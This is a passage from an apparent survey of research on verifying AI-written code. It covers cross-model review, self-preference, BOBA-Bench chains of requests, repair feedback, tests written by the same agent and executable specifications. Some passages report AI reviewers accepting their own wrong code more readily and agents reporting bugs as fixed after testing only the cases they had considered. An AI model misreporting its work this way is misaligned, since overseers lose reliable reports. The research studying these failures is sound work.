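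A second review is therefore more useful when missing an error would do serious harm and somebody can easily dismiss false findings. It is less useful when a fixer acts on every comment. The count of false findings is probably an overestimate, though. *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's later study of the same material, states that a finding counts as false if it identifies a real defect that nobody planted. Some second-round findings may have been of this kind.

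Giving the reviewer a conversation to read also distracted it from the original work. In a pilot test, Song instructed the reviewer to check the author's answers as well. In one case, three of its four new findings were complaints about those answers, not errors in the original work. New instructions to ignore the conversation only partly solved this.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found that a second review was better in a fresh session than in the session that had produced the work. The benefit of a fresh session for the first review is less clear. Song claimed a benefit in an earlier version of the paper, but the difference was not significant when all the runs were averaged.

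### Conversations that lose the answer

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C. In each pair, a designer suggested improvements and a programmer wrote the code. The study covered 12 pairs built from seven families of open models, and each pair could talk for up to 10,000 turns.

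Four pairs produced a correct program at the start. One of them, with DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, kept it until the end. The other three drifted away from it after 3, 21 and 69 turns and never returned to it. Usually the designer started the drift by bringing up a related topic, and the programmer followed. The remaining eight pairs never produced a correct program.

The repair rate in these conversations was zero, so any chance of damage would eventually bring accuracy down to zero. The only pair that avoided this had largely stopped working on the program and spent most of the conversation repeating instructions for compiling and running it.

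A pair's ability to produce working code did not predict its success either. Two pairs wrote code that compiled every time but was never the program the researchers had asked for. A pipeline that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted all of it.

The experiment poorly represents current coding agents. The models were fairly small and old, they couldn't compile or run anything, and nobody told them when to stop. The request was so vague that the researchers had to decide by hand which programs counted as correct. The experiment does support saving each version that passes the available checks, so that later discussion cannot destroy it. Basu and colleagues recommend watching for repetition and changes of subject as signs that a conversation should end.

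### Do models favour their own code?

A model might review its own code badly because it favors its own style, or because it still has the misunderstanding that caused the error. Hiding the code's style from the reviewer could help with the first problem but not the second, because the reviewer has to see the error to find it.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models prefer code for its style. They showed a model two solutions to a short programming task, one of them its own, and asked which was better without saying who wrote them. To account for real differences in quality, they asked other models to judge the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 itself chose Claude's solution 63% and 64% of the time, so Claude chose its own solution about 11 or 12 percentage points more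 often than the other judges did.

That was the only clear case among four pairs of models, and documentation explained it. Claude Haiku wrote more documentation than DeepSeek and favoured documented code, including code by other models. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and gave variables neutral names. When shown a single program and asked whether they had written it, the models did little better than chance.

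These results suggest that models have little bias toward their own code, although most of the models were small and the programs averaged only 7 to 20 lines. Choosing between two programs is also different from looking for a bug in one. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested a task closer to repair. It examined whether a model that wrote a draft is less likely than a fresh model to accept a correction to it, when a program has already confirmed that the correction is right. The effect was weak or absent among the four models tested.

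Evidence from outside programming suggests that models find their own mistakes harder to reject. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge answers to questions about medical images without knowing who had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors more convincing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also rated their own responses more highly than reference judgements did, so more reasoning does not reliably remove the bias.

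A model that accepts its own errors can still be a useful reviewer. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs without running any of them. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why the same model might do better the second time. The model can focus on checking a particular claim instead of producing a whole answer, compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, look up evidence, or follow a list of checks based on earlier failures. GPT-5.5 had only the first of these advantages, so a self-review with tools might have found more errors.

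### A different model or a better one

Teams often choose a reviewer model from another developer because they expect it to notice different mistakes. But a review may also help simply because the reviewer is a better model. The four reviewed pairs in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* make it possible to roughly separate these two effects.

On average, 105 of the 116 programs were correct after a review by Claude, the better reviewer, and 97 after a review by GPT-5.5. The average was 102 when a model reviewed its own code and 100 when it reviewed the other's. Each model wrote once and reviewed once in both of these groups, so differences in their overall skill largely cancel out. Using a different model as the reviewer therefore did not help and may have done slight harm, though a difference of two programs could easily be chance.

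The repairs gave a similar result. GPT-5.5 and Claude each repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts. If GPT-5.5 could find faults that Claude could not, it should have repaired more. Ten drafts are too few to rule out a benefit from diversity, and a pair of models with more similar skills might show one.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found stronger support for using different models, but not on code. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Their measure assumes that a writer keeps producing answers until the reviewer accepts one:

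gain from checking = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all the writer's answers that are correct

For example, suppose a writer is right 70% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The reviewer accepts 63% + 12% = 75% of all answers, and 63 / 75 = 84% of these are correct, which is 14 percentage points higher than the writer's 70%.

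The gain from review was largest when the writer and reviewer came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. It was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

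Differences in capability could still explain part of this. For each reviewer, the researchers averaged over all the writers in other families, and for a strong reviewer many of these are weaker models. A weaker writer has more room to improve, and its errors may be more obvious. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested how well models check difficult mathematical proofs and solutions, found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. Claude could not find errors in the stronger models' answers. GPT-5 missed more errors in Gemini's answers than in its own, so using a reviewer from a different developer did not guarantee a more effective check.

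Self-checking may also gain little because a model has already checked some of its work while answering. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models. Both groups gained almost nothing from checking themselves again. Older Llama and Qwen models used such phrases in only 1% or 2% of answers. The paper on the Claude and GPT-5.5 experiment offers a similar explanation for Claude's self-review results. Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write a program, and may have used the time to catch the errors that a reader could find.

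Song's later study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on the material with planted errors, all of it written by Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were Claude in a fresh session, GPT-5.4, and two older Gemini models. The study found no significant overall difference between single reviews by Claude and by GPT-5.4. On code, Claude scored highest on a measure that combines accuracy with the number of errors found, while reviewers from other developers did better on documents. The cheaper Gemini model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

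One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64, so GPT-5.4 may just be better at the task than Claude. A fairer test compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which the data allow for 145 of the errors. The mixed pair found 82 of these and the two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

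The study has other weaknesses that make small differences hard to interpret. Claude's three runs of reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison with the mixed pair used the best run. A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing its words with descriptions in Korean. Twenty of the 30 reviews in Claude's best run were in English, so the program may have missed some of its correct findings. Song also had to discard one run of self-reviews because most of its text appeared in a script that had created the record.

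The mixed pair still gives a useful estimate of how often two models miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors, but only 31% of those that Claude had missed. If the two reviews had been independent, together they would have found about 96 errors. They found 85, and both missed the other 65.

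## What happens when agents build on work nobody outside has checked

If nobody outside the pipeline checks an agent's work, a missed error stays in the code and the next change builds on it. A trial on single programs shows how many errors a reviewer misses, but not how those errors affect later changes. Cuadron and Gupta measured that effect with BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 programming requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects.

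Cuadron and Gupta based each request on a point in a project's history where the developers had changed the code and its tests together, and the new tests failed on the old code but passed on the new code. A language model wrote a specification from those tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then checked each specification, and Cuadron and Gupta kept only those that all three accepted.

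An agent receives the 20 specifications one at a time, each in a new conversation, and continues from the code written for the previous ones. After the agent submits its work, a separate program runs the hidden tests for every specification so far, but the agent never learns the results. The next specification follows even if the work was wrong, and the agent doesn't know that its task is part of a chain.

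A chain counts as complete if the program passes every hidden test after request 20. Ten models attempted each chain eight times, and on average they completed 51%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 66.7%, GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 came last with 39.2%. The agent got every request right when it came up and never broke anything that had worked in only 39% of attempts.

### How much of the loss is compounding

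Cuadron and Gupta contrast the 51% with the 95% of requests that the same agents complete one at a time. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent that completes 95% of requests would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) even if its failures were independent and never made later requests harder.

The stricter completion rate fits this simple calculation well. Among chains with no failure so far, the chance of failing the next request stayed at roughly 3% to 6% throughout the chain, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 5.5 it was about 2.8%, which predicts that 57% of chains would have no failures, and the measured figure for its first attempts was 56%. The stricter rate cannot capture harm from building on a mistake, because a chain fails the stricter test as soon as it contains one mistake.

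Different models also tended to fail first on the same requests. When two models both failed in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected if the positions of their first failures were independent.

### What a missed mistake does to the next request

To measure the harm directly, Cuadron and Gupta went back to points where an agent had submitted wrong work, then issued the next request as if nothing had happened. They counted only failures on that request's own tests, so the old mistake would not count twice. Across five models, the next request failed 27% of the time on average, compared with 9% after work that had passed.

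Requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, so the mistake explains only part of that gap. To account for this, three of the models were rerun on the same requests, starting from the developers' own code.

| Share of next requests that failed | After work that passed | After an unnoticed mistake | The latter requests, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
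| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

Harder requests account for about half of the increase for Claude Fable 5, more than a third for GPT-6 Astra and none of it for Kimi K3. The mistake itself added about 9 percentage points for Claude Fable 5, 15 for GPT-6 Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, although the difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance.

It is less clear how the mistake affects the next request. New code relying on a broken function does not seem to fully explain the effect, because next requests that did not touch the failed request's code also did worse, by 14 to 26 points on a small number of cases. The agent's memory of its wrong work is probably not the cause, since starting a new conversation on the same broken program did not help. A program with one known mistake may also contain others that no test covers.

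Mistakes also accumulate. Averaged over the ten models, the failure rate rose with the number of earlier requests that were still broken:

| Earlier requests still broken | Next requests that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| One | 11.7% |
| Two | 17.6% |
| Three or more | 26.4% |

Some of this rise must come from difficult projects, which produce many old failures and many new ones. But agents got only 27% of the tests that failed at some point to pass again, usually within a request or two. Of 1,697 chains in which something broke, 360 ended with every test passing.

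### Verified code, whoever wrote it

When agents get code right, it is nearly as easy to extend as a developer's. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether code is harder to build on simply because agents wrote it. They had agents retry each request until the code passed the hidden tests, then compared success on the next request with success when starting from the developers' code. Across eleven models, agents did on average 1 point worse on their own verified code, and the largest gap was 3.6 points. The comparison leaves out the hardest projects, because each model failed to produce any usable verified code for between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects.

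In 44% of the chains that failed, the first failure broke something that had worked before, and in 85% of those cases it broke something that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had added three labels that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command. The next request was to make the labels work in combination. In its new conversation, the agent saw from the history that the labels were only one change old and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them so that two no longer worked alone. The new test passed, but two tests from the previous request failed.

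In 38% of the first failures, every test for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke. A reviewer who checks only whether a change does what was requested would accept these changes.

Memory seems to matter. In earlier runs on the same chains, the agents kept one conversation throughout. Claude Fable 5 got all 20 requests right in 66% of those chains, compared with 36% when every request started a new conversation. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 also did better with one conversation, by 11 to 16 points. Cuadron and Gupta caution that results from the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, but the differences are large. An agent that keeps its history, or good notes, might complete noticeably more than the headline 51%.

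### Reviewers that could run the code

The ten models in the review experiment had a better chance than most of the reviewers described so far, because they could run the code. Each wrong implementation they judged was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. The reviewers did not know who had written the code and did not have the hidden tests, but they could write and run their own tests, with up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running time per review. They ran tests that exercised the code in at least 94% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no error rate by more than two percentage points.

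On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven were too lenient and three too strict, and the pairs show how they went wrong. The last column below is calculated from the other three, assuming every review ended in a verdict.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code refused | Refused only the wrong one of a pair | Refused only the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
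| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% | 7.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 had some ability to tell the correct version of the code from the wrong one. It refused only the wrong version about five times as often as it refused only the correct one. GPT-6 Astra gave both versions the same verdict in about 84% of pairs. A reviewer that refused code at random at the same rates would have refused only the wrong version in 25% of pairs, nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts seem to have depended mostly on the request and hardly at all on which version it was reading.

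GPT-6 Astra may have been right to object, because both versions could contain real faults that no hidden test covers. The hidden tests may also fail acceptable code. A model that examined the 4,787 failures in the main runs judged that in 795 of them (17%), a hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A reviewer would be right to accept such code. But if the same share of the samples labelled wrong were acceptable, a perfect reviewer would accept only 17% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77%.

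Several models were more lenient with their own code, even though nobody had told them whose it was. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code and 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected much less of their own correct code, so they were about equally poor at telling correct code from wrong code in both cases, and only their threshold for accepting it changed. The leniency did more harm with Claude Opus 5.5, which caught about a quarter of other models' mistakes but only 9% of its own.

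### When most of the work is right

Half of the code in this experiment was wrong. The share is much smaller in ordinary use, where a weak reviewer helps even less.

If agents submit 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them wrong, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews them with the error rates in the table, it flags 23.0% of the wrong pieces (11.5) and 7.8% of the 950 correct ones (74.1). Only about 12 of the roughly 86 flagged pieces are actually wrong. It accepts 38.5 wrong pieces and 875.9 correct ones, so the error rate among accepted work is 4.2% (38.5 / 914.4), compared with 5% before the review.

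GPT-6 Astra is a stricter reviewer but does no better. It would reject about 585 of the 1,000 pieces, and 4.9% of the work it accepted would still be wrong. Nearly all the rejected pieces would be correct, and a person or another agent would have to review them again.

### One message from outside

If agents can't tell when they are wrong, someone else could tell them. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the main runs with one change. If any of the requests' hidden tests failed after the agent handled a request, the agent got a repair attempt before the next one. It received the old specification and a message that outside verification had failed, with no hint of which test had failed or why.

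With repairs, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because each repair began in a new conversation and the agent had to work out again what the code was meant to do.

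Mistakes seem to stop causing later failures once agents repair them. In the runs with one continuous conversation, the request after a successful repair failed 7% of the time on average, slightly less often than the request after work that was right the first time. Agents presumably repaired the easier mistakes, though, which would make repair look more effective than it is.

Repeating the message that something was wrong helped less and less. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its mistakes after one message, 44% after three and 54% after eight. If every mistake had a 30% chance of repair in each round, eight rounds would have fixed 94%. Some mistakes were evidently much harder for the agent to repair than others, and in that case the repair loop formula predicts too high a limit. When the message named the failing tests, which gave the agent specific information about the failure, GPT-5.6 repaired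 46% in a single round.

Naming the tests helped more when repairs began in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes in one round when the message named the tests, compared with 17% after one bare message and 29% after four. Naming the tests also led to bigger changes, and 12% of those rounds broke something that had worked, compared with 7% of rounds with the bare message.

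### False alarms

An outside checker can also be wrong. On 100 of the chains, Cuadron and Gupta sent the failure message after every wrong submission and after some correct ones chosen at random. These agents kept one conversation throughout.

| Chains completed | No messages | No false alarms | One correct submission in ten flagged | One in two flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 47% |
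| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm because about 98% of the needless repairs left the work correct. But when each repair began in a new conversation, needless repairs broke something in roughly 4% to 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains when half of its correct submissions were flagged, 76% with no false alarms, and 69% with no messages at all. GPT-5.6 completed 41% with one false alarm in ten and 49% with no messages. That difference could just about be chance, and several models had not finished these runs, but it counts against the paper's claim that completion never falls below the level without a supervisor.

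Even the noisiest of these checkers never missed a wrong submission, which makes it far better than a reviewing agent. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 allow a rough estimate of what would happen if an agent's review triggered the repairs. In the example of 1,000 submissions, the review flags about 12 wrong submissions and 74 correct ones. At repair rates of 17% to 45%, the fixer would repair between two and five of the wrong ones. Its needless repairs broke something in 4.5% to 9.5% of cases, so it would break between three and seven of the correct ones. Mistakes that a reviewer notices may be easier to repair than average, but these figures give no sign that adding the review would make the work more reliable.

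### Why reviewers looked better on single tasks

These results seem to conflict with *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, in which one review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of correct GPT-5.5 programs by 18 percentage points. Much of the difference arises because the two experiments measured different things.

The reviewer in the contest experiment returned a finished program, so it could replace a draft with its own solution. Claude did at least as well alone, so it could have ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and reached about the same score. A reviewer that programs better than the writer can therefore produce this gain without being able to tell right code from wrong. The gain disappeared when Claude had also written the draft. In BOBA-Bench, the reviewers returned only a verdict. They also had little advantage over the writers, since all ten models completed between 93% and 97% of requests when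 they started from the developers' code.

The wrong code also differed. In the contest experiment, the reviewer saw every draft, and the instructions did not ask the writer to test it. The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, so they had probably already removed the mistakes that are easy to find by running a program. The pairing also made the wrong code harder to spot. Every wrong sample needed a correct partner by the same model, which excluded requests that the model could never do, where failures might have been more obvious. The pairing also meant that a reviewer that solved the request afresh could not rely on its own answer, at least when it reviewed its own work.

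Contest problems also suit a reviewer because the statement contains everything that matters and the program fits in one file. In a larger program, whether a change is right may depend on behaviour that the current specification doesn't mention, as it did with the command labels.

Together, the two experiments suggest that review helps most when a weaker writer has produced an untested draft, and least when a capable writer has already tested its work and considers it finished. Most teams that use current agents are closer to the second case. A direct test would have the BOBA-Bench reviewers return corrected code instead of a verdict, and the contest reviewers return only a verdict.

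### How far the benchmark represents real work

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code at the start of their first chain. The requests in a chain are also less tightly linked than the word "chain" suggests. The longest run of requests that each use something an earlier one introduced is typically about six steps.

Models wrote and audited the specifications for the requests, and no person has reviewed them yet. On one in five requests, two strong models had each failed all eight attempts, even though they started from correct code. An audit of those specifications then either found no gap in the text or led to a rewrite. During the chains, agents passed these requests only slightly less often than the others, so these requests can't account for much of the loss.

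Some of the models had probably seen the projects in training, since three of the Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled changes almost word for word. They did not complete measurably more chains from the projects they had memorised, but the data can't rule out a moderate effect. Four models were also tested with three other agent tools (the software around the model), and completed no more chains with them, and often fewer.

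### Other long runs

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with a different design. It gave ten agents 73 features from real projects in four programming languages, each built in 2 to 10 stages. An agent worked on all the stages of a feature in one session and received no test results. On average, agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time and finished with a fully working feature 28.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, these rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents passed a stage's new tests 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% of the time when it had failed. In about 95% of the cases that followed a failed stage, they never noticed the earlier error.

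Wang and colleagues do not report testing the same stages starting from correct code, so their gap of nearly 48 points also includes the effect of harder features and weaker agents. In BOBA-Bench, the equivalent control removed a large part of the gap for two of three models. In Wang and colleagues' study, only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked had lost earlier behaviour, whereas losing earlier behaviour was the most common first failure in BOBA-Bench, where agents started each request with no memory of the last. This difference supports the idea that memory protects old behaviour.

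Some long trials don't measure what happens after a mistake. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 successive changes to make to a web server and counts how many they complete before the first failure, so none of the counted changes builds on a known error.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents working together often fail to use available evidence of a mistake. The study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions, not writing code. The original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, something later contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response ever removed the error. That last result is weaker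 than it sounds because the sample contained only failed runs, and a team that corrected its error would often have succeeded. The figures also depend on a language model's annotations. The unused contradictions are more informative because they show that the agents already had information that could have exposed the error. Adding another agent with the same information would have helped only if that agent had acted on it.

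## Tests, specifications and proofs as checking layers

A model that checks a program by reading it has to predict what the program will do, and it can make the same wrong prediction as the program's writer. Running the program shows what it does. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function that searches a piece of text from a given starting position. Its loop reads the character at the current position before checking that the position is within the text. If the starting position is beyond the end, the function reads memory outside the text. When asked whether this was safe, older Gemini models sometimes replied that the length check prevented the problem, although the check comes too late. A second model could easily make the same mistake. But a tool that watches for memory errors while the function runs from such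 a position can detect the error without relying on a model's prediction.

Someone still has to choose the input and judge the result. A memory error is a bug in almost any program, but a team can recognise an ordinary wrong answer only if it knows something about the correct answer. Outside checks differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from and how many inputs it covers.

### What each check can establish

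| Check | What it needs | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | The code alone | The program is well formed and uses each kind of data consistently | Most wrong answers |
| Human-written tests | Inputs with their correct outputs | The program is right on those inputs | Faults on any other input |
| Randomised property tests | A rule that every output must obey | No generated input broke the rule | Rare inputs, and wrong outputs that obey the rule |
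| Comparison with a reference program | Another program that the team trusts | Both programs gave the same outputs on the inputs tried | Rare inputs, and faults that both programs share |
| Machine-checked proof | A specification in formal notation | The program meets the specification on every input | Whatever the specification omits or gets wrong |

Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list shows how a property test works. Suppose the user wants one copy of each number, in the original order. The rule could be that the output contains every number in the input exactly once and no others. The test runs the program on thousands of random lists and checks each output against the rule. It would catch a program that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4, because the 2 is missing. It would accept 4, 3, 2, 1 for the same list, because the rule doesn't cover order.

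A comparison with a correct reference program would catch the wrong order too. A team may have such a program when agents rewrite an old system in another language or make it faster.

The table ranks the checks by how much they can establish, but a particular check may establish much less. For example, a proof that a program never crashes does little to show that its answers are right.

Even a compiler catches many mistakes. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 pieces of model-written code that failed to compile or failed while running. They also found that the seven models often left out basic input checks, and many compilers accept code without them.

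Human-written tests can help an agent as it works. In one version of their experiment, Cuadron and Gupta let the agent see the developers' tests for earlier requests. Success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Some of the gain may have come from names and conventions that the tests revealed.

Teams can also stack many automatic checks. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a pipeline with 28 gates that can each block a change. One gate applies 188 fixed rules, and many of the others check that the code and tests contain the elements the specification requires. No gate uses a language model to reach its verdict. But the gates can't establish whether the code reflects the specification's intent beyond their specific checks. The pipeline offers an optional review for this by three models from different companies,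 with another model to settle disagreements, so this part depends on models' opinions again.

### When the writer also writes the test

When an agent writes both a fix and its test, the two can share one incomplete reading of the request. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may change how the function handles other lists, then test only those. The test passes and the agent reports the bug as fixed. Running the test shows how the program behaves, but not whether that is what the user asked for. More tests by the same agent may all leave out the empty list. Cuadron and Gupta, who cite this work, found that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of submitting something wrong.

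A test can share the code's error because the test's author misunderstood the request in the same way, or read the code and assumed its behaviour was intended. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, isolated the effect of reading the code by using bugs that people had made in real Java projects. One faulty method for comparing text wrongly reported that "abc" differed from "abc" when the two were stored in different kinds of object. A model that saw this method wrote a test requiring them to differ.

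In one study, 11 models, most of them now old, wrote tests for 318 faulty methods. In some trials, the model worked from a description of the code's intended behaviour instead of the code. It had written that description after reading the faulty code.

| What the model saw | Tests that required the bug | Tests that caught the bug | Methods in which a test caught the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
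| The faulty code and the description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
| The description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |
| Neither | 1.6% | 2.5% | 55 |

Models caught bugs in more methods when they saw only the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding code than when they also saw the faulty code. A description of the method helped most when it was given instead of the code, and hardly at all when it was given alongside the code. Stronger models may not avoid the problem. The models that caught more bugs when they saw the corrected code also tended, when they saw the faulty code, to write more tests that passed only if the bug was present.

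Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a similar effect with code written by models. For each of a set of short Python tasks, they selected the wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests. Five models then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the wrong program or in a new one that contained only the task. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. The tests caught about 14% of faults when the conversation contained the wrong program and 25% when it contained only the task.

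Instructions to reason step by step did not close the gap, and neither did more tests. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked and revised its tests after seeing the code, it wrote 78% more tests than when it worked from the task alone, but caught fewer faults. In both of the main arrangements, the tests ran at least 95% of the programs' lines on average. High line coverage, which many teams use to judge their tests, is therefore weak evidence that the tests check for the right answers.

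Starting a new conversation prevents the model from copying errors out of the code, but the model can still misunderstand the task the same way again. This may partly explain why even the better tests missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had also deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find.

### What good and bad tests do to a repair loop

Tao and colleagues studied whether separately written tests help an agent repair code. One agent writes a test from a bug report and the unrepaired code, without seeing any attempted fix. The system accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. Another agent, which can't change the test, then revises its fix until the test passes or it has made five revisions.

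The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects with hidden tests. They used the same small Qwen model to write every fix and changed only the source of the tests. Below, a test counts as valid if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed on the developers' fix.

| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% |
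| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The Qwen model after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's official tests | | 69.4% |

The untrained model's tests made the results worse, presumably because some led the fixer to replace a correct fix with a wrong one.

A model's own tests can still help if they are good enough and it writes them separately. When GPT-5.6 wrote both the tests and the fixes, it solved 85.7% of the problems, compared with 81.5% without tests. In one case from Django, a widely used web framework, the first fix did not handle an empty list, and the test exposed the mistake. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, GPT-5.6's tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest the gain was small because each test covered one behaviour, while many of these problems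 required several. They also acknowledge that separate conversations do not make the two agents' errors statistically independent.

### Is review without an executable specification circular?

The independent researcher Christo Zietsman argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that it is. An executable specification states required behaviour in a form a machine can check. For example, given ten items and five items per page, the second page must show items 6 to 10.

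He begins by arguing that a reviewer without an executable specification has only the code, and so can check whether the code is consistent with itself but not whether it does what somebody wanted.

Zietsman also assumes that the writer and reviewer learned from similar material and so tend to make the same mistakes. A reviewer from a different company may share fewer of them, but it still has no statement of what the code should do. Zietsman concludes that such reviews check code against the models' own assumptions, and that an executable specification avoids this circularity because its result doesn't depend on what any model learned.

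The experiments described earlier support the premise about shared mistakes, though the overlap is only partial. The premise that the reviewer has only the code is weak, because most reviewers also receive a written request and can show that the code contradicts it. If the request says that two firms must never see each other's data, but the code files results under the user's number alone, a reviewer can point out that results for user 7 at one firm would be filed with those for user 7 at the other. The reviewer doesn't need an executable specification to find this contradiction. Anyone can check the argument, and an agent can turn it into a test.

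Zietsman's own experiments partly support this objection. He planted one bug in each of five short functions and had Claude review each function five times without a specification. The bugs were textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early, and Claude found them every time.

In another experiment, the bugs broke rules specific to particular professions. Zietsman noticed that comments in the code stated those rules, which gave the reviewer, Claude, a specification to check the code against. After he removed the rules from the comments, Claude still found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, in which the code used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points.

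Four reviewing tools then each examined five more functions, again five times per function, and found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. No tool ever detected a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes may serve as a main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five reviews, while Gemini detected the mistake in all five.

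Executable scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. The medical rule was not in the code and was apparently missing from the models' knowledge, so someone had to supply it. Stating the rule in the request might have worked as well as writing a scenario.

The argument therefore holds for a reviewer that has no statement of what the code should do, but a written request makes review non-circular in principle. It often doesn't make review reliable. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench had written specifications and could run the code, yet they were right only 53% of the time. Scenarios have the advantage of checking the same behaviour the same way every time, so they also catch later changes that break it. But if an agent writes both the scenarios and the code from one request, it can put the same misreading into both. Zietsman leaves it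 to people to decide whether the scenarios describe what they want.

### Errors in human-made tests

Human-made tests can also be wrong, even after careful review. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

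In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type information. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had requested. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

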